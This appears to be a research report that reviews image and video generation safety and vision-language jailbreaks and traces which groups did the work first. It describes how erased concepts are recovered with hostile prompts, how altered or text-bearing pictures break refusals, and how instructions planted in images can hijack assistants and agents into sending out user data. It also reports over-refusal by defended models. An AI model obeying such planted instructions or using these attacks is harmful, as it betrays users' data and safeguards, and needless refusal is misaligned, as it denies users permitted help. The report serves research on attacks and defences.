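*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure might work. It may make the model less likely to produce the concept at all, or it may only disrupt the guidance that leads the model to the concept. In the second case, the model can still draw the concept, and a different input may make it do so. The team is from Northeastern and New York University and includes Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had helped develop the original method.

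Lu and colleagues study models from which a concept has been erased. They test the models with hostile prompts, look for remaining traces of the concept, and examine what the models generate in its place. They report a tension between limiting side effects and resisting hostile prompts. A developer who erases nudity while preserving a model's ability to generate "woman" and "person" may therefore make it easier for hostile prompts to produce nudity again.

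*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that erases a concept, calculates an embedding that would bring it back, and erases that embedding too. For inappropriate content, the method repeats this cycle three times. This blocks the ways to recover the concept that the calculation finds, but an attacker who searches differently may find others.

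### Checking the finished picture

Stable Diffusion's original output filter used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to convert each finished picture into a vector. It blocked the picture if that vector was too close to any of 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. It applied stricter limits to pictures that resembled depictions of children.

The developers published the filter's stored vectors but not the words they encode. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not screen for violence or gore.

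Even for sexual content, the filter could miss explicit pictures because CLIP summarises a whole picture in one vector, so harmless details can outweigh a small explicit part. The researchers suggested checking separate parts of each picture. The filter also mistakenly blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden.

Rando and colleagues objected to the secrecy as well. The developers said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit language. But without documentation, companies that built products on the model couldn't know they needed a separate filter for violence.

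### Image defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mostly tried to make image generators safe by changing the models' weights. Of the 25 defences against harmful output that *Safety at Scale* lists for diffusion models, 22 use concept erasure and 3 steer generation. Researchers have since proposed methods for erasing several concepts together (*Mosaic*, 2026), for erasing thousands of concepts, and for erasing concepts from newer types of generator. By April 2025, researchers had also adapted direct preference optimisation, a training method used for vision-language models, to image generators.

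SafeGen, which a Chinese team presented at a computer-security conference in 2024, also changes the model instead of filtering prompts. In the *SafeGuider* study's tests with hostile prompts, SafeGen removed between 59% and 92% of nudity, depending on the test. *PromptSafe* (2025) criticises it for often producing vague or empty pictures.

PromptSafe adds trained vectors to the user's prompt. In its developers' tests, 2.36% of the images generated with it were unsafe, compared with 6.22% for a similar method, 8.33% for SafeGuider and 11.07% for a well-known erasure method. Developers usually report that their own method performs best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

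*Detect-and-Guide* (2025), another steering method, relies on I2P and an automatic nudity detector, as the first studies did, and its evaluation covers only sexual content. Such narrow testing leaves models less protected against other harms. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five openly available models with unsafe prompts adapted from news captions, and people judged 1,500 images. The models produced harmful content for 89.2% of prompts about gore, 47.6% of those about sex and 43.6% of those aimed at stereotypes.

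The five models included versions that members of the public had retrained to get around restrictions, and these were especially prone to sexual content. For published models, such retraining is a more basic problem than clever prompts, because it can restore what a developer removed. But every model tested produced gore at a high rate, including the standard ones with built-in safeguards. Rando and colleagues had found four years earlier that Stable Diffusion's filter gave no protection against violence, and violence was still the category that open models handled worst.

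### Video

*T2VSafetyBench* (2024), whose listed institutions include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was an early test of text-to-video models. It covers 12 kinds of risk, including pornography, violence and political sensitivity. Its prompts come from real users, language models and existing jailbreaks. No model did best on every risk, and the more useful models tended to be less safe. One likely reason is that models with a poor grasp of prompts also fail to make the harmful videos requested.

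One of the 12 risks is specific to video. Events that are harmless individually can become harmful in a certain order. In an invented example, a politician greets a businessman, accepts an envelope and then signs a contract, but no single frame shows a bribe. According to *Two Frames Matter* (2026), *T2VSafetyBench* samples frames from each video and combines automatic judgements with human review. An automatic judge can miss this kind of harm if it sees too few frames or doesn't consider their order, though *T2VSafetyBench* reports that GPT-4's judgements generally agreed well with human ones.

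Research on attacking video generators started late. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) still describes such attacks as scarce. By this report's count, the running jailbreak list, which extends to November 2025, includes 39 papers on attacking image and video generators, only one of which is about generating video. Defences include SafeWatch, a 2024 guard model that checks videos against rules the operator can adapt, and explains its decisions.

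Many video models now accept a starting picture as well as text, so a user could combine an ordinary photograph of a real person with a mild instruction to produce a humiliating video. Vision-language models also have this problem of harmless text and harmless pictures becoming harmful together, but here the output is a video of someone who may never have agreed to it. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to SafeGen, tests for this risk with 392 pairs of pictures and prompts. It also found a trade-off between quality and safety across the five models it tested.

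### Models that both read and make images

Liu and colleagues distinguish two designs for models that can read and generate images. Some connect a language model to a separate diffusion model. Others, such as Emu3, use one network that produces text and images token by token.

A model's design affects which defences a developer can use. Safe latent diffusion and the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues both change a noise estimate, which Emu3 doesn't make. But a model that also writes text can refuse in words, so a developer can train it with the methods used for chat models.

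That ability does not guarantee safety, as the low refusal rates of Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 in the January 2026 tests showed. Few researchers had studied attacks on combined models by then. The running list has only two papers on such attacks. One concerns voice, and the code for the other is on an account belonging to Meta's researchers.

### Where the work comes from

| Work | First public | Main location | Contribution |
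|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and colleagues | October 2022 | Switzerland | Test of an output filter |
| Schramowski and colleagues | November 2022 | Germany | Steering, I2P |
| Gandikota and colleagues | March 2023 | United States | Concept erasure |
| MMA-Diffusion | November 2023 | Hong Kong | Attack |
| SafeGen | 2024 | China | Change to the model |
| GuardT2I | 2024 | Hong Kong | Prompt filter |
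| *T2VSafetyBench* | July 2024 | China | Test set for video |
| Lu and colleagues | May 2025 | United States | Tests of erasure |

Western groups produced the three earliest works in the table, including the prompts that many later papers use. Chinese-affiliated groups started much earlier on vision-language models, publishing several well-known attacks and test sets in 2023. China's share of the founding work therefore looks smaller for image generators than for vision-language models. Its share of later work may be just as large, but eight selected papers aren't enough to tell, and the running list doesn't give affiliations for its 39 papers.

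Two of the eight works are Chinese-affiliated, or four if Hong Kong counts as part of China. GuardT2I would count even if Hong Kong did not, provided its co-author Xiao Yang is the Tsinghua researcher of that name who worked on both 2023 studies of vision-language models. That seems likely given the subject.

Yijun Yang's work supports the view that image-safety research grew out of earlier computer-vision research. He won awards for his master's degree at Tsinghua, then took a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Before MMA-Diffusion, he published methods for detecting pictures altered to fool classifiers, and afterward he co-wrote an attack on vision-language models.

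The Chinese works in the table date from 2024, well after China's rules on synthetic media took effect and after Western groups had introduced the main defences. This timing doesn't fit well with the view that state demand drives the field. State demand may matter more for the work on labels, watermarks and fake faces.

The choice of harms shows signs of political concerns. "Political sensitivity" is one of the 12 risks in *T2VSafetyBench*, and PromptSafe has a separate political category, in which 4.48% of its pictures were unsafe. Its developers say that other defences often neglect this category. But the category isn't necessarily about censorship, since Western companies also worry about fake pictures of politicians. In 2022, OpenAI did not let its DALL·E model depict real people.

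### Content moderation or a new problem

Much of this research resembles the content moderation that social networks have done for years. It deals especially with nudity and violence, and often uses classifiers that could also sort uploaded photographs. Schramowski and colleagues based their list of unwanted subjects partly on content policies such as the one for DALL·E. With a different list, the same tool could remove protest banners instead of gore. The researchers warned that others could use similar techniques for censorship, and urged developers to state openly what their models suppress.

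Moderators deal with existing pictures, but a generator can create new ones that show a real person in a scene that never happened or contain nudity the user didn't request. If the model's weights are public, people can run it without going through a platform, so any lasting safeguard has to be part of the model itself. This raises a question that ordinary moderation does not, which is whether a developer can remove an ability from a trained network and verify that it is gone.

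People concerned with AI safety more broadly took an interest early. One of Rando's co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported two of the researchers behind the original erasure paper. Research on erasure has a better claim to novelty than work on nudity filters, because a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model would face the same difficulty. The model may stop responding to the obvious request but keep the ability behind it.

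## The view that much of this work repeats text safety

Sceptics accept that a picture can get a harmful request past a model's refusals, but doubt that this problem needs a separate branch of research. They argue that most image test sets also state the harm in words, that training on text fixes most of the weakness, and that easy tests and unreliable judges inflate the results of both attacks and defences. Much of the evidence for this view comes from research within the field, some of it from Chinese institutions.

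### Harm that the text already states

A test of vision-language safety should need the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that many don't. They worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Beihang University, all of which had helped produce the kind of image-safety research they were criticising. A test item "leaks", in their terms, if a judge finds it unsafe from the text alone:

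judge(text, picture) = judge(text) = unsafe

They checked four public test sets with Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision.

| Test set | Harmful with the picture | Also harmful as text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (Gong and colleagues) | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV, requests without a jailbreak | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, image version | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

Almost every pair that the judge labeled harmful was harmful even without its picture. A judge that ignored pictures would produce the same result, and this judge did poorly in the guard-model comparison described earlier. Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a second judge, which partly guards against that problem.

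The leak matters less for some of these datasets. VLSafe's prompts state the harm in the text by design, and Gou and colleagues used them to show that adding even a harmless picture can make a model less likely to refuse. A test with this leak can still show that adding a picture changes the answer, though not whether the model understands text and picture together.

The SafeBench result also needs careful interpretation, because the version that Hu and colleagues checked apparently included the harmful question in both the text prompt and the image. The original typographic attack put the harmful words only in the image.

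### A test set without the leak

Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 pairs in which the text looks harmless. In one example, a picture shows drugs and syringes while the question mentions only "this equipment". They made the pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote picture descriptions and harmful questions about dangerous objects or situations. For existing pictures, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL wrote the questions.
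2. GPT-4o reworded each question to remove the harmful content, and discarded those that were still harmful or had lost their meaning.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the described pictures, and Qwen2-VL had them redrawn until they matched.
4. GPT-4o removed mismatched and safe pairs, and the researchers reviewed the rest.

GPT-4o answered safely only 21.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8% and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model 6.6%. The next table shows how training changed LLaVA's rate of safe answers on the older sets and on VLSBench.

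| Training of LLaVA-1.5, 7B | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Supervised, text only | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Supervised, images and text | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| DPO, images and text | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |

Text-only training did about as well as training with pictures on the older test sets, but worse on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training is enough where the text states the harm, and that developers need image-text training where it doesn't.

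The VLSBench results for Qwen2-VL, a stronger model, favour the sceptics more than that conclusion suggests. Text-only training raised the model's safe rate from 13.8% to 67.4%, and image-text training raised it to 78.4%. Text-only training thus achieved 83% of the gain from image-text training, even though the benchmark was designed to defeat text-only methods. For the two LLaVA models, the shares were 50% and 31%.

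Some of the difficulty remains even without images. For 200 of the pairs, Hu and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description and asked ordinary language models the question. Llama 3.1 answered safely 33.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 22%. These models had all the information in words and still usually missed the danger, so much of what VLSBench measures is the ability to recognise implied harm, which text-only research could also study.

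A written safety instruction also helped LLaVA more than any of the training methods. It raised the safe rate to 44.5% on 500 of the VLSBench pairs, while the best training method, PPO with images and text, reached 35.5% on the full set. But every pair is supposed to be unsafe, so the benchmark can't show whether the instruction or the training made LLaVA refuse harmless requests.

The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about how to fix safety problems than about how to find them. Text-only tests did not reveal that a harmless picture could stop a model from refusing, even if text-only training can largely fix the problem.

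### Unlearning from text alone

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, made the strongest claim for text-based safety work. They reasoned that a vision-language model turns every input into vectors for its language model, so if the language model unlearns harmful answers, it shouldn't matter whether the request came as words or as a picture.

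Unlearning reverses ordinary training for selected answers. The team changed only the language model's weights, in order to reduce

total loss = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(original, new)

L is large when the model is unlikely to give a particular answer. Because of the minus sign, training makes harmful answers less likely, and the second term makes refusals more likely. D measures how far the trained model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from the original model's. For the text version, the harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset from Peking University.

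The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by Llama Guard, on two sets of image attacks.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV, small set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | n/a |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, images and text | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Supervised, images and text | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

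Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rates in about a sixth of the time, and results for a second LLaVA model were similar. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pictures, because the image-text unlearning used only typographic attacks from the small set by Gong and colleagues. Supervised training on the more varied JailbreakV did much better. Chakraborty and colleagues say that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures, but they did not try image-text unlearning on a broad set. Their broader claim that pictures add nothing goes beyond this evidence.

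Textual unlearning may also damage the model. In the Riverside tests, accuracy on questions about pictures barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.5%. But when Hu and colleagues evaluated a LLaVA model trained this way, it scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet, because it kept repeating itself. The two groups may have trained their models differently, but safety is of little use in a model that can't answer ordinary questions. Text-only supervised training is better evidence for the sceptics, since LLaVA's MM-Vet score went from 29.8 to 30.6 after it.

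### Attacks and defences that both look easy

By late 2024, simple attacks succeeded against most open vision-language models, and simple defences cut those attacks' success almost to zero. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) took this as a sign that the tests were flawed. They worked at the National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus.

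One explanation is over-refusal. Models trained on VLGuard, and others protected by a safety prompt called AdaShield, often refused to describe harmless photographs. They also refused many harmless questions adapted from MM-SafetyBench, though some of those questions made little sense without their pictures.

Another explanation is the scoring. Guo and colleagues told three models to answer every question and then say "I'm sorry". The typographic attack's measured success rate fell almost to zero because the keyword rule counted each apology as a refusal. On MM-Vet, which contains only harmless questions, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, even though Qwen2-VL still answered almost as accurately as before.

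The researchers also tested a text-only filter by giving a language model only the typed request and measuring how often it failed to refuse. Llama 3.1 missed 0.7% of VLSafe's requests. A larger version missed 2.8% of the typographic set when its prompt named the kind of harm to expect. A real filter wouldn't have that hint, and without it the same model missed 35.2%.

The blind filter did much worse when the request depended on the picture. On MM-SafetyBench, four language models missed between 42% and 88% of requests paired with images containing words. Adding a written description of the picture cut the smaller Llama model's miss rate from 78% to 38% on one version of the test, though it didn't help every model. The VLSBench results agree with this. A text filter can replace an image-reading one on some test sets, but on others it needs information about what the picture shows.

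Guo and colleagues also question whether some requests that are labelled harmful in safety datasets should be. VLGuard's unsafe requests, for example, include asking for the brand and price of an alcoholic drink in a photograph, or who the actors in a picture are. Guo and colleagues predict a cycle in which researchers publish a test set, defences soon beat it completely, and someone publishes another. That cycle would suit academics who need publications, but it could continue without making models much safer.

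### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

If two judges scored the same answers, one would hope for similar verdicts. Guo and colleagues compared a keyword rule with Llama Guard using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Most of the values were close to zero or negative. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all answers are safe. If two judges each flag a different 2% of the answers, they agree on 96% of them, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce about the same agreement. The two judges might then report identical attack success rates while disagreeing about which answers were harmful.

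Overall rates also differ. The table lists published results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, without any defence, on two well-known tests that put words in pictures.

| Study | MM-SafetyBench | Typographic attack by Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original study of each test | 72% | 84% |
| VLGuard | n/a | 90% |
| ECSO | 52% | n/a |
| SPA-VL | 23% | n/a |
| Guo and colleagues | 87% | 66% |

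The ECSO study used only eight of the 13 MM-SafetyBench scenarios. In the original study, the eight more plainly harmful scenarios averaged 55%, so the choice of questions probably explains most of that gap. Differences in judges, prompts and sampling could explain the other gaps. A defence that lowered LLaVA's rate from 87% to 30% in one laboratory would still look worse than the undefended model did in the SPA-VL study.

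Changing the judge can also reverse a conclusion within a single study. Chakraborty and colleagues compared textual unlearning with supervised training on JailbreakV. With Llama Guard as the judge, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after unlearning and 6.8% after supervised training, but with a keyword rule the rates were 5.1% and 0%. The ranking also reversed for their second model.

Suppose researchers know a judge's recall (the share of harmful answers it catches) and its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Then

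measured rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* gives the dedicated classifier a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. If half of a model's answers were harmful and these values held, the classifier would label 58% of them harmful. Recall among the three general chat models tested ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. With a precision of 0.9, a chat model would label 3% of the same answers harmful at the lowest recall and 36% at the highest. Placing one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed such judges' verdicts between 39% and 88% of the time.

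Newer judges still give different results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of multi-turn text jailbreaks, reports that two recent safety classifiers differed by about 30% on the attack success rates of two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, so it reports results from several judges.

This criticism applies to text research as much as to image research, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also doesn't undermine every image result. Gong and colleagues, for example, used human judges for both typed and drawn questions, and the increase they found in the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 is too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many comparisons of success rates combine unlike tests or rely on poor measurements. A comparison that changes only the form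 of the question avoids the first problem.

### Perturbed images that seldom transfer

An adversarial perturbation threatens a closed model only if an attacker can compute it on another model and transfer it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such transfer on more than 40 models with public weights. Most of the researchers worked at American universities or at Anthropic.

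Each attack optimised one image to make a model comply with many harmful requests. The image always worked on the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but failed on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the first. Optimising an image against eight models at once did not make it work on others either.

Image jailbreaks transferred only between near copies of a model. In one test, the models started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data. Scores for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight closely related models at once worked almost as well as attacking the target itself. But changing the order of training blocked transfer completely. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that serious efforts had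 mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that they were impossible.

The earlier attacks that transferred to Bard and GPT-4V mostly made the chatbots misdescribe pictures. To make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse, the altered picture must have the right effect deeper inside the system.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and then into an output:

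f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute exactly the same outputs while arranging its internal numbers differently, as if someone had rotated them by a matrix Q. Altering the input affects both networks equally. Adding a change δ directly to the representation shifts the first output by w · δ but the second by w · (Qδ). For the most effective δ and a random rotation, the average size of the transferred effect is

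√(2 ÷ πH)

of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues treat text as the real input of a vision-language model and a picture as a change to its internal state. This is partly an analogy, because an attacker does alter pixels, and altered pixels transfer well between ordinary image classifiers. Their experimental results are still consistent with this view. They optimised a string of text against two vision-language models at a time, then tested it without an image on 14 others. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with those used for optimisation. The image encoder seemed to matter little.

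Researchers have since reported adversarial images that transfer better between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes earlier perturbations as fitted too closely to one model, and claims strong transfer with a new method. How attacks are judged may again explain part of the difference in results, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of text prompts, reports that weak judges greatly overestimate transfer.

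Many image attacks, including typographic ones, don't rely on perturbations. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested image-text attacks on nine open and six closed models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 resisted the kind of attack that worked on most models, but were especially vulnerable to another kind that was less effective against open models. Poor transfer therefore weakens the case for research on perturbations more than the case for image-safety research as a whole.

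### Harms beyond forbidden answers

Most image test sets measure whether a model will say something toxic or help with a crime. In VLSBench, violence makes up 26% of the pairs, illegal activity 24%, self-harm 17%, sexual content 15%, hate 12% and privacy 6%. None of its 19 subcategories covers a model deceiving its own user or helping with biological weapons.

The January 2026 evaluation by Ma and colleagues has a similar gap. They tested language models and image generators, but not models that answer questions about pictures, against official frameworks that cover chemical, biological and nuclear information and the manipulation of people.

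A high success rate for fraud requests is poor evidence about biological weapons, because developers may train hardest against the worst requests. This weakens one possible defense of the existing sets, which is that their requests can stand in for worse ones because a picture that gets a model to help with fraud may also get it to help with something worse.

Image safety matters more for agents that operate a computer. These agents use screenshots to decide what to click or type, and the person trying to cause harm may not be the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a train ticket on a page where the image in an advertisement contains an instruction to send the user's details elsewhere. A filter that reads only the user's request would find nothing wrong. If the agent obeys the instruction, a judge that looks for toxic sentences could also miss the harm, because the harm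 is an action.

Guo and colleagues describe hidden triggers and instructions planted in outside material as more complex threats than openly malicious requests, and call for tests built around agents. They also cite *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper that claims a single image can jailbreak a million agents exponentially fast. Tianyu Pang, one of its co-authors, had worked on the early Tsinghua studies of transferable attacks. Ye and colleagues give further examples of harm that involves no forbidden request, such as an altered medical image that leads to a wrong diagnosis or a tampered road sign that misleads a self-driving car.

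Text research is still useful here. Agents that read only text can also encounter planted instructions, and Guo and colleagues suggest training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, which could help in both cases. Software can also turn visible words on a screen into text for an ordinary filter to check, but this doesn't work for a perturbation, which contains no words. An attacker would still need a perturbation that works on the agent's particular model, so the danger is greatest for agents built on public weights, where the attacker can compute one directly.

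## Who came first and who took the work up

Tests with images can expose failures that text tests miss, but Chinese research on these failures widened the safety agenda only if it led others to act on them. Publication dates show who reported each problem first, while later benchmarks, company documents and international reports show whose work others used.

Researchers can influence a field by showing that a problem exists, supplying most of the measurements that others rely on, or changing what developers do before they release a model. A group may do one of these without doing the others.

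### Words that misled CLIP in 2021

Research on typographic attacks goes back at least to March 2021. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the inner workings of OpenAI's CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used written words to classify pictures, he suggested researching typographic attacks, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked. In examples from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture.

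The 2021 finding concerned only wrong labels. CLIP doesn't answer requests, so it has no refusals to bypass. But developers later used CLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA and other vision-language models, which inherited some of its ability to read text in images.

### The attacks of 2023

LLaVA's developers described their model in April 2023, and attacks on vision-language models followed within weeks. Zhao and colleagues, most of whom worked in Singapore, posted an attack on 26 May, but it only made models describe pictures wrongly.

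In June 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues) showed that an altered picture could also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Five of the six authors worked at Princeton and one at Stanford. They took 66 insulting sentences and altered a picture until it made a model likely to write them. The same picture then made the model obey many harmful requests unrelated to those sentences. The attack worked on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

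Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the number of inputs an attacker can choose from. In MiniGPT-4, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. They compare the number of possible pictures with the number of possible 32-word texts, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

possible pictures = 256^(3 × 224 × 224) ≈ 10^362,507

possible texts = 10,000^32 = 10^128

Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, so an attacker who wants a picture to look normal has far fewer to choose from. But if each colour value can move by at most 16 in either direction, it still has up to 33 options, which allows about 10^228,579 pictures. This number matters because the gradient lets an attacker search the pictures efficiently, not because a large number of inputs makes a model weak by itself.

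Shortly afterwards, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Stanford, the University of Washington and ETH Zurich compared attacks through text and pictures in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). The best existing text attack made GPT-2, which has no safety training, produce chosen toxic words 84% of the time, but it succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been trained to avoid such language.

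That low rate did not prove that safety training worked, because the existing tools also failed in test cases where Carlini and colleagues knew that a successful text attack existed. Altered pictures did make vision-language models produce toxic language, so the team predicted that better text attacks would work as well. A group led by Andy Zou soon published a much stronger one. Early image research thus gave a warning about text-only models, so ideas did not move only from text to images.

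Both teams presented their results as a problem for AI alignment. Carlini and colleagues mention the fear that a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity, in which case a single successful attack could be devastating. Western researchers therefore linked image attacks to the broader safety agenda within weeks of the first papers.

In July, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) described an attack on the user, unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out. The user asks a chatbot about a picture or recording that someone else has altered, and the chatbot follows the instruction hidden in it. The chatbot can keep following that instruction later in the conversation because it also reads its own earlier answers.

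The Cornell Tech team in New York demonstrated this on two open models but reported no success rates. The attack was also easy to notice because the instruction appeared in the chatbot's first answer.

In September 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues at Harvard, Cambridge and Berkeley measured such attacks more systematically in *Image Hijacks*. Their example was a personal assistant that had access to private data and could send emails. The table compares attacks using pictures whose colour values changed by at most 8 with a text attack on the same version of LLaVA.

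| Attacker's aim | Altered picture | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write a chosen sentence | 99% | 13.5% |
| Make it write an email command that sends out the user's text | 73% | 0% |
| Make it answer harmful requests | 92% | 82% |

Pictures worked only modestly better than text for jailbreaks, where Zou's new text attack also did well, but much better for the two aims that would harm an innocent user. A fourth attack, meant to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, succeeded 85% of the time with no limit on changes to the picture, but only 5% of the time with changes of at most 8. Bailey and colleagues also tried pictures on a model they had not attacked directly, and none worked.

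### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, dated 25 September 2023, describes the company's safety work before it released image input widely. OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022 and given its first outside users access in March 2023, before any of that year's attacks on vision-language models described above.

OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether the model would follow them. It also replaced up to two words with pictures in each request from its text-only tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence. OpenAI wanted to ensure that images did not offer an easy way around the model's text safeguards, which is the central concern of the later Chinese papers.

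OpenAI then trained the model on human-checked examples of harmful requests in which pictures replaced some of the words. It also extracted text from uploaded pictures and passed it to its existing text filter. In its own evaluation after this training, the model refused requests for illicit advice 97.2% of the time. With all its safeguards, the model refused every harmful request in a set of screenshots.

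OpenAI had also identified the problem of text and pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. Its examples, which replaced words with pictures, tested only a simple form of the problem, because a model that recognises the objects in the pictures can reconstruct the original harmful sentence. Requests that only imply harm, like those VLSBench tested in 2024, are harder.

For image jailbreaks, OpenAI cites only the Princeton study by Qi and colleagues. It could not have cited the typographic attack by Gong and colleagues or *MM-SafetyBench*, which both came out later, in November, but the study by Zhao and colleagues had already been public for four months.

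### What the dates show

| Date | Work | Where the authors worked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Goh and colleagues | OpenAI | Written words changed how CLIP labelled pictures |
| May 2023 | Zhao and colleagues | Mostly Singapore, also Tsinghua and Renmin | Altered pictures made vision-language models misdescribe them |
| June 2023 | Qi and colleagues | Princeton, Stanford | One altered picture broke refusals of many requests |
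| June 2023 | Carlini and colleagues | Google DeepMind, Stanford, Washington, ETH Zurich | Pictures succeeded where text attacks were too weak |
| July 2023 | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Cornell Tech | Pictures and sounds carried instructions from a third party |
| September 2023 | Bailey and colleagues | Harvard, Cambridge, Berkeley | Pictures controlled a model's output in several ways |
| September 2023 | Dong and colleagues | Tsinghua, RealAI | Altered pictures misled commercial chatbots |
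| September 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | A developer tested and trained against image jailbreaks |
| November 2023 | Gong and colleagues | Mostly Tsinghua | Words in pictures raised average attack success from 44.8% to 82.5% |
| November 2023 | Liu and colleagues, *MM-SafetyBench* | Shanghai, Midea, Oxford | A public test set of 5,040 samples |
| Early 2024 | Li and colleagues | Renmin | Even a blank picture weakened some models' refusals |

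The earliest paper in the table to attack vision-language models counts as Chinese-affiliated only because two of its seven authors worked in China. It came at most five weeks before the Princeton study. Based on the table, the Princeton study was probably the first to show that a picture could make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Chinese groups did not discover typographic attacks either. OpenAI had described the basic effect in 2021 and tested screenshots by September 2023. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who cite an earlier example by Greshake and colleagues, had also tried visible written instructions, but the method did not work on the two models they tested. In November, Gong and colleagues added a version that worked on six open models, a measure of how much the picture contributed, and 500 questions that others could reuse.

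The early groups worked largely independently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the Princeton and Google DeepMind studies as independent of their own and concurrent with it, and Bailey and colleagues also call the other attacks concurrent. So many teams published within four months that the field would probably have started at almost the same time without any one of them.

Expertise in computer vision helps explain who was ready to do this work in 2023, but China wasn't the only place that had it. Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind also took methods from attacks on image classifiers and applied them to chat models, much as the Tsinghua group did.

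### Use by other researchers

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, is a clear example of a Western benchmark that includes images. It came from researchers at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft. Of its 510 requests, 110 (about 22%) come with a picture. One asks for help defeating a lock shown in a photograph.

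HarmBench included images partly because "multimodal attacks have been observed to be stronger than text attacks", citing Carlini and colleagues. It also cites four other studies of image attacks, all Western. It does not cite Zhao and colleagues, the Bard study, Gong and colleagues or *MM-SafetyBench*, although all four were public by February 2024. Its harms are based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection. HarmBench would therefore probably have tested images even without any Chinese research on the subject.

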